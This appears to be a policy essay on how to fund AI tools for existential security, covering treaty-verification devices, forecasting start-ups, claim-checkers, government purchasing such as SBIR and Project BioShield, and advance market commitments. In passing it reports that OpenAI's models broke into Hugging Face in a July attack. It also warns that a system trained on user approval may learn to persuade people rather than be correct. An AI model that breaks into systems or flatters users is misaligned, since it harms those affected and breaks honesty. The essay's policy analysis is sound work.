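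Parts of the technology needed for verification may find customers sooner. Nvidia already sells chips with "confidential computing", which protects data during processing, and verification could build on a stronger version. Forethought suggests that AI auditors might start with private business. An AI auditor could confirm to investors that a company is financially sound without showing them its detailed accounts, or confirm that a manufacturer's goods are ethically sourced without naming its suppliers. These customers would pay to make the auditor accurate and discreet, but they wouldn't need it to withstand sabotage by an intelligence service.

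### Demand that depends on an agreement

The market for verification depends partly on agreements, because a company that has not agreed to any limit has no reason to pay for proof that it is keeping one. But governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't check, a lesson IFP draws from nuclear arms control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

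AI companies might still want the tools ready in advance. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because nobody could check which ones were training new models. Better tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance of such a treaty, which would cost the company $10 billion without verification tools and $2 billion with them. Its expected loss is $200 million without the tools and $40 million with them, so having them ready is worth $160 million. But its competitors would benefit too, and each company can wait for another to pay. Working tools would also make a treaty more likely. If they raised the chance from 2% to 10%, the company's expected loss would be $200 million with or without them. A company that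 expected a larger rise would be better off financially if nobody built the tools.

Governments can have a stronger reason to pay early. IFP cites the precedent of Project Vela, in which ARPA, an American defence research agency, developed ways to verify that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. ARPA began the work in 1959, during talks but before any treaty was signed. IFP now proposes that a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy fund AI verification, partly through prizes.

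In 2026 an agreement on AI began to look more likely. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and for placing outside evaluators in AI companies (McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*).

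OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September, and in December they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Even so, auditors now have six rich prospective customers. California has also passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

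The supply of auditors has not kept up with demand. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the strong system proposed in Massachusetts, under which auditors would see models before release and could question companies. Training more auditors may take longer than many people realise. If donors had paid to train auditors a few years earlier, more would be available now that companies want them.

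The companies being inspected may also end up paying for the inspection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of AI computing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. An organisation that can't afford its own computing has to rely on the company it is investigating, though the payment does not show that METR softened its findings.

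Hiring auditors creates only part of the demand for verification technology. An auditor who works for a cooperative American company can ask for documents and interview staff. IFP thinks that domestic agreements may need no new technology, because a court can punish a company that lies. Rival states have no such court to enforce an agreement between them, and both have the money and skill to tamper with equipment.

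Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Companies could start before any treaty exists, and auditors would become customers for better meters and spot checks. A company would probably agree only if its rivals did too, or if a government required it.

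### Would paying customers prefer collusion?

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small groups seize power, companies fix prices and criminals organise. AI companies might also use them to collude against the rest of society. The danger is greatest for confidential tools, since outsiders can't see what the parties have agreed.

Some of these uses would be very profitable. Suppose four cement makers together sell $1 billion of cement a year and secretly agree to raise prices by 10%. If their customers have to keep buying the same amount, the companies gain $100 million a year. That gain goes to a few companies that can easily pay for software, whereas the benefit of a treaty is spread over everyone.

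Cartels often fail because members secretly undercut one another. A neutral system would solve that problem if it could read each member's sales records and report only whether that member had cheated. An AI inspector would provide the same service for a treaty.

Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, which limits the market for tools that help companies do it. A respectable vendor couldn't advertise such a tool, and most large companies would not want to leave evidence on the vendor's servers. But a product can help competitors coordinate without being sold for that purpose. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential data and keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled the case in 2025.

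Most paying customers will probably want coordination tools for lawful purposes. They may still prefer confidentiality features that would also help colluders, because honest companies want to keep their costs and plans secret too. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation, where everyone can inspect the process, or in widely available tools that show how an organisation's rules could be abused. A donor or public agency could make that openness a condition of funding. If only one vendor required it, that vendor might lose business to a competitor that promised secrecy.

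## Would the market supply the missing tools anyway, only later?

Some tools that have no customers today may have them later. Politicians would like to know which policies will prove popular, academics which papers will replicate, and companies in merger talks would like better terms. If they will pay for such help once it works well, a donor who funds a forecasting or negotiation tool now is paying for something the market would soon have supplied without the grant.

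OscarD, who does grantmaking and research at Macroscopic, a funder of AI safety work, objected in a comment on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's essay that most epistemic and coordination tools would probably appear by default, though extra effort could bring some forward. OscarD argued for concentrating on automating research into AI safety, governance and strategy, because companies have less reason to fund that automation and people already in the field are unusually well placed to do it.

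Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should make AI applications a focus immediately, and that more than half might do so later. OscarD's figure was closer to 5%. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, that is 300 people against 50. The 300 would include people automating safety research, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt count as an AI application. OscarD would put most of the effort into automating safety research, which might leave fewer than 25 people for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation combined.

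Neither percentage comes from a calculation. In a podcast with Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob called the 30% a loose number meant to give a sense of scale. Qureshi's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, is more cautious than the essay and calls for perhaps a few hundred more people. Qureshi agrees that working on something with a commercial incentive usually makes less difference.

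In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt agrees with OscarD that these tools will eventually have markets. But he argues that bringing a tool forward can be worthwhile even if it arrives only a little sooner, and that the versions that matter most for existential risk may not be the most profitable ones. He also points out that the objection applies to OscarD's own favourite, automating safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in doing it.

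An AI company has a strong reason to pay for research that makes its models follow customers' instructions, and a weaker reason to pay for research that mostly protects the public. Similarly, some forecasting tools serve paying customers, while others mostly benefit the public. The market may supply one kind within months and never supply the other, so asking whether it will supply "forecasting tools" is too broad a question.

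### What nine months are worth

Forethought finds it hard to imagine getting an important application built decades sooner. The possible gain may be only weeks or a few months for applications that are already in fashion or most obviously profitable, but many months or even years for those that are poorly rewarded, hard to envision or held up by something other than AI.

Getting a tool slightly sooner matters when it changes which capability comes first, as with DNA screening. In Qureshi's example, good verification tools arrive a few months sooner, so AI companies settle their safety commitments before anyone has built a dangerous system.

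Suppose, as an invented example, that the market would deliver a tool at the end of month 24, and a subsidy would bring that forward to the end of month 15. Each month, there is a 3% chance that the need for the tool arises, if it hasn't already. The chance that the tool still hasn't been needed is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%, after 15 months and 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, after 24 months. The difference, about 15%, is the chance that the need first arises in the nine months between the two delivery dates.

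| When the need first arises | Chance | Effect of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 15 | 37% | None, because the tool isn't ready either way |
| Months 16 to 24 | 15% | The tool is ready only because of the subsidy |
| After month 24 | 48% | None, because the market's tool is ready too |

The 15% is the chance that the need arises during the nine months gained by the subsidy, not the chance of averting a disaster. If the tool would make the difference in only one emergency out of ten, the subsidy changes the outcome 1.5% of the time. If the subsidy brought the tool forward by only one month, from month 24 to month 23, the chance of the need arising in that month would be 1.5%, even before accounting for whether the tool would make the difference.

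If no company would ever have built the tool, the subsidy would matter whenever the need arose after month 15, which is 63% of the time. Under these assumptions, subsidizing a tool that companies would never build is worth about four times as much as subsidizing one they would build nine months late. OscarD's objection substantially lowers the value of early funding but does not eliminate it.

The steady 3% is a crude simplification that spreads the chance evenly over the months because nobody knows the date. A danger that depends on one particular AI capability arrives when that capability does. The subsidy is decisive if that happens in month 20, but achieves nothing if it happens in month 10 or month 30.

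Qureshi supports the case for early work with the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Companies delivered them within a year once governments and patients wanted them. That was a fast response to demand, but it still came almost a year into the pandemic, and some AI tools for existential security have to be in use before an emergency starts.

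### How a head start disappears

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that early funding can fail to have an effect for several reasons. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, which leaves little to speed up. They may also do less themselves when a donor funds similar work. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on a negotiation tool, and a foundation then gives $4 million to a project that does much the same. If the company expects fewer sales and cuts its budget to $6 million, total spending is still $10 million and the tool arrives no sooner.

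Even if the donor gains a lead, later commercial investment may cancel it unless the donor keeps paying. Work that takes a team a year today may take AI systems an afternoon in two years' time, so that anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The work may also become irrelevant because the underlying technology has changed, as happened to older machine translation systems when deep learning arrived. In the podcast, Vaintrob compares this kind of effort to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way.

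Moorhouse raised a version of this worry on the podcast. AI has improved mainly through general models trained with increasing computing power, and each new model tends to have the abilities that specialists had added to the last one. Vaintrob answered that a boost that lasts only until the next generation of models can still be valuable if a serious problem comes up before then. The boost can also be large. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 paper by Epoch, an AI research group, which found that better fine-tuning, prompting and supporting software could improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used to train it would.

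The appendices suggest where a lead might last. The market may take a year or two to catch up, and a funder can choose tools that the market rewards poorly. A good demonstration can also persuade companies to invest, and their later spending then adds to the lead instead of cancelling it. Some work will still take time however good AI becomes, because it depends on people or on biological experiments.

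Cotton-Barratt and OscarD agreed that the private notes of international negotiators would be very valuable for training AI systems. A project that began recording talks now, with permission, might have five years of material by the time AI could build a good negotiation tool overnight. A project that waited until then would have the software but no data to train it on. Companies are unlikely to collect such notes speculatively, because there are few customers and they would be secretive.

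Early money is probably better spent on data, relationships with users and methods of testing than on software built around today's models. Such software is the easiest thing for the next model to replace. The other three are harder to replace and would also be useful to a commercial builder if one appeared.

### The market came quickly for forecasting

OscarD's prediction has held up well for forecasting tools. In March 2025, an essay by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave building AI forecasting systems as an example of useful work. That August, the London start-up Mantic raised $4 million from investors including the trading firm DRW (Tech.eu, *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*, 2025). By April 2026, former Meta employees had founded Sooth Labs to help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events, and the company was raising about $50 million at a valuation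 of roughly $335 million (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events*, 2026).

The products improved just as fast. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had judged a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such agents.

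Trading helps explain the speed. A company with an accurate forecaster doesn't have to find customers, because it can bet on the forecasts itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%, which Alexander notes could be luck. Profits like these give companies equally strong incentives to improve their forecasts and to keep them private.

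Specialised forecasting systems now match or beat top humans, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). This suggests that a donor who funded a general-purpose AI forecaster in early 2025 would have gained roughly six months at most before an ordinary subscription could do the job. The gain would have been smaller still because commercial start-ups were building specialised forecasters anyway. In the invented example, if the specialised model arrived in month 18 and the general one in month 24, the need would first arise between those dates about 10% of the time.

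A forecasting tool that traders paid for can also answer a question about public health at little extra cost. This blurs the distinction Qureshi draws in arguing that the market will build forecasting tools for financial trading by default but has much less reason to build systems that predict other things. When FutureSearch, which reports beating the stock market, let Alexander try its system, Alexander chose a question about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. So the market may supply the capability for everyone but leave others to ask the public's questions, publish the answers and get officials to read them.

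The market may also fail to supply tools for the hardest questions. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. An ordinary forecast might estimate whether the Democrats will win the next election, while a conditional one would estimate how their victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Officials choosing between policies need conditional forecasts, but these are much harder to check because only one of the possible election results ever happens. A company can compare thousands of ordinary forecasts with what happened, but it can't observe the effect of a policy that a government rejected.

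### What stays scarce when AI does the development

The forecasting start-ups still employed people to build their products. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens as AI systems do more of that work. In 2024, model quality was the main constraint on epistemic tools. By 2026, when the article appeared, many useful tools could run on existing models and mostly lacked serious development effort. As AI takes over development, that shortage should ease too, and progress will depend on computing power, on whether people adopt and trust the tools, and on ways to measure how good the tools are.

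Cheaper development should make some tools profitable that are unprofitable today. The hypothetical claim-checker described earlier brought in $500,000 a year and cost $5 million a year to run. If its costs halved every year, it would make its first profit in the fifth year. Until then it would lose about $7.4 million in total, while giving readers benefits worth $400 million. In this case the market would eventually supply the tool, and a donor could cover the early losses knowing roughly when they would end.

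Commercial demand also brings in enormous amounts of computing power, but the owners use it for whatever earns the most. Forethought therefore wants to build interest among AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments before automated development arrives, so that some of them are ready to pay for the computing these tools need.

Companies are good at getting tools adopted when the users are their customers. They design the screens, train the staff and answer the phone. They will do much less of this for a ministry that buys one licence. Suppose a ministry takes 12 months to approve any new software, so that a tool finished in month 24 comes into use in month 36. Cutting the approval to three months would bring the tool into use nine months earlier, even if it were built no sooner. This may be the cheapest speed-up available, but no vendor would earn enough from a single ministry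 to reform its approval process.

Companies can earn trust for a tool that may not deserve it. People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early product can keep its position after better ones appear. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and worries most about tools that track misinformation, where a commercial product might also promote itself and disparage its rivals. Building such a tool well has so far required editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. Once computing power becomes the main requirement, a well-funded propagandist can build one just as easily.

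Trust lock-in, more than delay alone, weakens the argument that the market will build these tools by default. If the market's version arrives first and is mediocre, users may already trust it and not switch to a better public version. Forethought's remedies include tools that outsiders can inspect and public testing by organisations with less money but better incentives than the large developers.

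Measures of quality are the most uneven of these inputs. AI coding tools improved quickly partly because a computer can check whether a program works. Forecasters can check their predictions by waiting to see what happens. Forethought proposes training language models only on data from before a certain date, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on past events whose outcomes weren't in the training data. Trading firms also have strong reasons to want such models, but they might not share them.

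There is no comparable test for an AI system that helps people think through philosophical or strategic questions. A good explanation and a merely satisfying one can feel the same to the reader. Developers could ask people to judge the answers, but human judgement becomes relatively expensive as machines do everything else, and a system trained on users' approval may learn to persuade rather than to get things right. Customers will pay for answers they like, so more commercial demand could make this problem worse. Errors could have serious consequences, because governments might rely on such systems when deciding, for example, whether some AI systems are conscious and deserve protection.

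### Telling "later" from "never"

We can't tell from a tool's absence alone whether it will come late or never, but we can observe other evidence in the meantime.

One clue to whether the market would eventually supply a tool is whether anybody already pays for a slower, human version. Before AI could forecast well enough, organisations paid teams of superforecasters thousands of dollars and waited weeks for the results. That spending was a sign of demand, and start-ups followed it. Governments pay diplomats and arms inspectors, which shows that they value negotiation and verification. But each government pays for its own people, so we can't infer much from their salaries about who would buy a neutral system that serves both sides.

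Falling prices help show whether the market would eventually supply a tool. If the cost drops by 90% and new buyers or builders appear, cost was the obstacle and the market was only late. If the tool becomes free and organisations still don't use it, as with many of Metaculus's forecasts, waiting for a lower price won't help. Nor will it help with tools that the natural buyer would rather not have, such as a public ranking of chatbots' honesty.

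Which version companies sell also matters. Suppose that by the end of 2027 several firms offer excellent private forecasts, but none publishes its forecasts on wars or pandemics while they are still useful. The market would then have supplied the capability but not the public good of published forecasts, and a funder could pay an existing company to publish for far less than it would cost to build another forecaster.

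Whether competitors enter the market is harder to interpret. Forethought guesses that markets may take a year or two to adjust, so a popular tool that still has no commercial rival after three years looks like one that companies don't want to build. But if the existing tool is free because a donor pays for it, companies may be staying away for that reason. The evidence is better where no free version exists, or where a donor has announced when the funding will stop.

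A funder can more easily judge whether the market would supply a tool later by writing down, before making a grant, when it expects a company to offer the same tool. If companies offer it sooner, the next grant should go elsewhere. If the date passes without a company offering it, even though a model that anyone can rent has been able to do the job for two years, the claim that the market will eventually supply it becomes much less plausible.

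## Does government purchasing get neglected tools built?

When private customers won't pay for a tool, a government sometimes will. The simplest way for a government to create demand is to buy the tool for its own use. For example, a foreign ministry could pay for software that compares treaty terms.

A government can also pay more than later customers will. Suppose the first 50 devices that meter a data centre's power use cost $200,000 each because engineers assemble them by hand, while a factory could make thousands for $20,000 each. Most data-centre owners would wait for the cheaper version. If a government spends $10 million on the first 50, the maker learns how to build the device and has a reason to set up the factory.

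If nothing is ready to buy, an agency can fund a prototype. A government can also create demand without buying anything itself. For example, a law that required every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders would create customers for screening software. Rules on disclosure, liability and insurance work less directly, by making a danger more expensive for the company that causes it.

### Small awards from the US Air Force

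The best evidence on whether government buyers can get new technology developed comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which US federal agencies fund research at small companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US Air Force used the programme.

The Air Force traditionally issued calls for specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Companies that won a first award under either kind of call could apply for a second, worth $300,000 to $2 million, to build a prototype.

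Winners usually do better than losers in later years, but that may only mean that the Air Force picked better companies. To test whether the awards themselves help, Howell and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the cutoff for funding. Three officials score each proposal independently, and the budget determines how far down the ranking the awards go. If there is money for 20 awards, the company ranked 20th gets one and the company ranked 21st does not, although their scores may be almost identical. If the companies just above the cutoff later do much better, the award is the likely reason.

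The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

| | Open call | Conventional call |
|---|---|---|
| First award | About $50,000 for 3 months | About $150,000 for 9 months |
| Chance of a later military contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
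| Chance of later venture funding | About 12 points more than from a conventional award | No effect |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain |
| Chance of further SBIR awards | No effect | Higher, but the evidence is weak |

The effect on military contracts is large compared with the share of companies in the sample that won one, which was only about 17%, but the margin of error is wide. Anduril, which makes military hardware and software, is an extreme example. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts.

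A $50,000 award can matter this much because it lets a young company show investors that a very large customer is interested. The conventional calls seem to have mainly helped companies win more research awards. Officials worry about "SBIR mills", companies that live on such awards and never sell a finished product.

Open calls attracted younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley, so part of the difference could come from who applied. Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional call and later to an open one. Winning the open award still raised their chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture funding in this group was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after adjusting for company age, size and technology. The evidence that open calls help is therefore stronger for military contracts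 than for venture funding. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in showing that its reform had worked, but the comparison at the cutoff leaves fairly little room for favouritism.

These results are encouraging for companies that sell security software or forecasts, because they could sell the same product to the military and to banks. The estimated effect on military contracts was larger among companies outside aerospace and defence. A device that checks compliance with an AI treaty has no such second market, so an investor would see a company with one or two possible customers. The study also counted any later military contract as a success, even one for a different technology, so a company might win an award for a neglected tool and then grow by selling something else.

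### Vaccines with one customer

Project BioShield is an example of government purchasing where there was no private market. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, American drug companies said they had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on treatments for attacks that might never come. Congress responded in 2004 with $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The health department could agree on a price and quantity years before a product was finished.

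By 2014 the government had committed $3.3 billion to 12 products under Project BioShield, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. This included about $1.45 billion for anthrax vaccines and treatments, $1.1 billion for smallpox and $476 million for botulism. The government ordered 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people who cannot safely take the older one. It later used that vaccine, now called Jynneos, against mpox, a related disease.

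BioShield's first and largest contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The vaccine was unstable, so in December 2006 regulators blocked a clinical trial that VaxGen had to start by a fixed date. The department cancelled the contract the next day (CIDRAP News, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006).

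GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), an investigation by Congress's audit office, blames both sides. Officials signed the contract while the vaccine was at an early stage and nobody had solved the main manufacturing problems. They told GAO they had been 80% to 90% confident of success, but this was a subjective judgement. VaxGen lacked important expertise and had few ways to raise more money, yet it accepted a deadline that would have been unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. Neither side knew at the outset what tests the vaccine would have to pass for emergency use, or exactly how the government planned to use it. GAO found that other biotechnology companies had begun to doubt whether the government could say clearly what it wanted.

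The government changed its approach and created a new agency, BARDA, which took over BioShield's purchases and also paid companies to develop products far enough to be worth buying. Congress moved about $1.8 billion, almost a third of the original purchase fund, into this development. By 2014, companies could also receive up to half of a BioShield contract's value before delivery, as they reached agreed milestones. Regulators had approved or cleared 110 BARDA-supported products by March 2026, but many came from BARDA programmes other than BioShield.

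BioShield received $825 million for 2025, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), in which the industry coalition asked for $1 billion for 2026. The first purchase is only part of the cost, because medicines expire and need replacing. Once regulators approve a product, responsibility for replacing it can pass to the national stockpile, which has a separate budget. This happened with an anthrax treatment and a botulism antitoxin in 2025, and up to 11 more products should follow by 2029, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a forecast by the health department's preparedness office.

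ASPR estimates that replacing these 13 products would cost $947 million in 2029, more than the stockpile's whole budget request of $750 million for 2026. ASPR warns that without more money, the country could lose products that have no commercial market, along with what it spent to develop them.

GAO found a partial remedy for a similar problem in 2007, when anthrax vaccine worth more than $100 million a year was at risk of expiring unused. The armed forces vaccinated troops routinely, so a shared stock could have supplied them with the oldest doses first. AI tools can also become outdated in storage, because chips change and attackers find new weaknesses. A verification tool that auditors used every week would be easier to keep in working order than one that a government bought and stored for a future treaty.

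BioShield bought products that had almost no other customer, so government purchasing can provide demand where there is almost none. However, there is no group of near-identical losing bidders to compare with the winners, so we can't see what would have happened without the program. In 2014, the government also still lacked treatments for many of the threats it considered most serious.

### Making other people buy

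In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed ways to give AI companies' customers more reason to demand safety. Its report, *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), draws on dozens of interviews with AI companies, investors, officials and others. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be fairly cautious customers, since a failure could disrupt essential services or kill people. Consumers have less reason to pay for safety that mainly protects others. For example, they may worry that a chatbot will leak their messages, but not that it could help a stranger attack a power station.

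Even cautious customers can't favor safer products if they can't tell which ones are safer. AI companies publish documents about the risks of their models, but these are mainly useful to specialists, and a hospital would struggle to use them to choose between two products. CNAS wants the government to require clearer information for customers and investors. It also suggests requiring companies to report the most serious incidents confidentially to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates advanced AI models.

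CNAS also wants clearer rules on who pays when an AI product causes harm. That could be the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or the business that used the product. A developer that expected to pay would have more reason to buy tools for testing and monitoring its models. Insurers could charge less to companies that used such tools, but some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general policies because they can't estimate the risk.

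Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. In an earlier example, a company with $1 billion of assets would pay at most $1 million a year to remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. If a law required the company to carry $50 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $50 million a year. A tool that removed the danger would then be worth roughly $50 million a year to the company, provided the insurer was convinced that it worked. That is about fifty times as much as before, but only 5% of the expected damage. CNAS wants independent bodies to certify AI products, which would help insurers judge whether the products are safe.

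These rules would mostly help risk-targeted tools, because someone can be held responsible for the harms those tools address. They would do little for epistemic and deliberation tools. For example, voters who believe a false rumour because nobody has built a good claim-checker have nobody to sue.

CNAS's last suggestion for shaping demand is that governments set high safety standards for their own purchases, which private buyers might then copy. For this to work, officials need to want safety and be able to evaluate AI systems themselves. CNAS points out that a government may instead press companies to remove safeguards from military or police systems, and cites the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example.

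### Contracts and fast lanes

IFP wants the government to pay AI companies directly. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to sign contracts with the leading developers. These contracts could subsidise computing for safety researchers, strengthen the teams that monitor models, or pay for installing verification technology.

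This money would not buy very much. IFP has proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI. If each person cost $250,000 a year, salaries would take $46 million and leave $38 million for everything else. A single cluster for building verification prototypes could use up most of that, although IFP hopes AI companies will provide much of the hardware. Contracts with rich developers might also pay for work they would have done anyway. CAISI could reduce that risk by concentrating on measures that mainly protect outsiders, such as letting a rival check how a company uses its chips.

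IFP would spread the work on verification among several agencies. DARPA would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. Either could use SBIR grants to support start-ups until they had a product to sell. IFP's proposed consortium would coordinate a pilot data centre with all the necessary equipment.

Starting with prototypes avoids VaxGen's first problem, a huge order for something that nobody yet knows how to make. The requirements would still be uncertain, because governments haven't agreed on what an AI treaty would limit. A device that reliably detects the training of new models would be of little use if the treaty restricted automated research instead. IFP wants the consortium to decide early which activities its members need to verify and by when, but the answer may still change during negotiations.

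Other proposals would help public agencies buy AI faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump reportedly signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. An earlier version allowed 90 days. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) welcomes the order but calls for a permanent way for selected government teams to get new models quickly.

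Much of this route already exists. The Defense Department can use contracts that are exempt from some of the usual purchasing rules, and agencies can approve frequently updated software through continuous monitoring, without restarting the approval process for each version. The Foundation for American Innovation wants agencies to treat AI models the same way.

A faster route would help buyers like the ministry in an earlier example, which took 12 months to approve any new software. But a faster route for frontier models mainly speeds up access to products that companies already intend to sell. The foundation would also start with cybersecurity, intelligence, defence and critical infrastructure, so a team that runs public consultations would still have to use the ordinary purchasing system.

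### What happens at city hall

Ordinary government purchasing is hard on the nonprofits and small companies that build most deliberation tools, partly because purchases come at irregular times. Suppose a company with a payroll of $60,000 a month completes a successful trial for a city in March, but the city can't sign a $400,000 contract until its new budget begins in January. The company needs $600,000 to pay its staff for those ten months, more than the contract is worth. A large polling firm can move its staff to another client's project while it waits.

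Officials also have reasons to choose a supplier they know. They will probably get more of the blame for a failed survey if they hired an unknown start-up than if they hired a famous firm. New America's *Striking Balance between Public Procurement and Digital Innovation* says that government IT departments prefer familiar technology because their staff already know how to manage it.

A shortage of technical staff can keep governments from using even free tools. Polis and Decidim cost nothing to download, but somebody has to install them, adapt them and explain the results. A city without such people may have to hire consultants, which may make an ordinary survey cheaper. People Powered's *Take contracting issues into account* (2022), part of a guide for officials choosing online participation platforms, warns that buying technology can be a major hurdle for people in government.

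The way a city describes what it wants can also decide the winner in advance. A deliberation tool can compete if the city asks for help finding a housing plan that most residents could accept, but not if it orders an online survey of 5,000 residents with results by age and district. The Air Force results support the broader kind of request. However, the Air Force's open calls worked partly because winners could hope for enormous military contracts and sales to private customers, while a company that does well in one city can hope for little more than similar work in another.

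Cities could increase the reward by buying together. If 300 of them signed one contract at $20,000 each per year, it would be worth $6 million annually. That would not interest many venture funds, but it could support a nonprofit or a modest company for as long as the cities stayed in the contract. The cities could also split the cost of checking the tool's security instead of each paying for its own review. The main difficulty would be getting 300 councils to agree on the same product.

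Buying a tool also does not guarantee that anyone will use the result. A council can run an excellent consultation on a housing plan and then approve the plan it already had. If that happens often, residents will stop taking part, and the tool will become less useful to other cities too.

### Would people trust a truth-checker bought by their government?

Governments will more readily buy epistemic tools for private use than for public use. A defence ministry might pay well for forecasts of a rival's chip production, but like a trading firm, it would want to keep them to itself. The purchase would help develop the technology without informing the public. A health agency has less reason for secrecy, since an outbreak forecast does more good if hospitals can see it too. A government that pays for such forecasts could require in the contract that they be published.

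Government purchasing is harder for tools that judge public statements. People use government weather forecasts without much suspicion, but they have more reason to distrust a tool that judges whether the officials paying for it are telling the truth.

Suppose a government pays the $5 million a year that the hypothetical claim-checker costs to run. The tool finds that the finance minister and the leader of the opposition have both misquoted the same unemployment figure. Readers may well believe the verdict on the minister, because it embarrasses the government that pays for the tool. Opposition supporters have reason to doubt the verdict on their own leader, even if it is correct. The company running the tool will also want its contract renewed, so it might judge ministers more leniently over time. If half the public ignores the tool, politicians will have much less reason to fear it.

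The government could give the money to an independent body for ten years at a time and let opposition parties help choose its board. It could also require the claim-checker to publish its methods and evidence, so that critics could look for bias. These measures would make political pressure harder to apply, but a later government could still change the law or cut the funding. Some citizens would also distrust the tool whatever its rules were.

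It would be safer for governments to pay for what fact-checkers need and leave the verdicts to others. They could publish searchable archives of speeches and official statistics, or fund software that traces a claim to its source. Newspapers, researchers and opposition parties could use these without having to trust the government's opinion of who was lying.

A government that buys chatbots for hundreds of thousands of employees could also require each model to pass public tests of honesty as a condition of purchase. This would create a paying market for Forethought's tests of epistemic virtue, which otherwise depend mostly on donors. Ordinary users would benefit if developers sold them the same improved models. But because a government could use the tests to reward chatbots that agree with it, outsiders would need to see them.

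## Can an advance promise to buy, or a prize, create a market?

The American government ordered a new anthrax vaccine from one small company, VaxGen, and lost two years when the company failed. A funder can avoid choosing a company by making an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, any future product that meets a stated specification. Companies decide for themselves whether to attempt the product, and the funder keeps its money if none succeeds.

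A company that pays for its own research will make the attempt only if:

chance of success × promised margin > cost of development

The margin is what the company would earn from all its sales after paying to manufacture the product.

### The arithmetic of a promise

Suppose a start-up could spend $20 million developing a device that records how a data centre uses its AI chips. If the device works, 1,000 data centres will each buy one for $10,000. Each device will cost $5,000 to make, so the total margin will be $5 million. But the device has a 40% chance of working, so the expected margin is $2 million, a tenth of the development cost.

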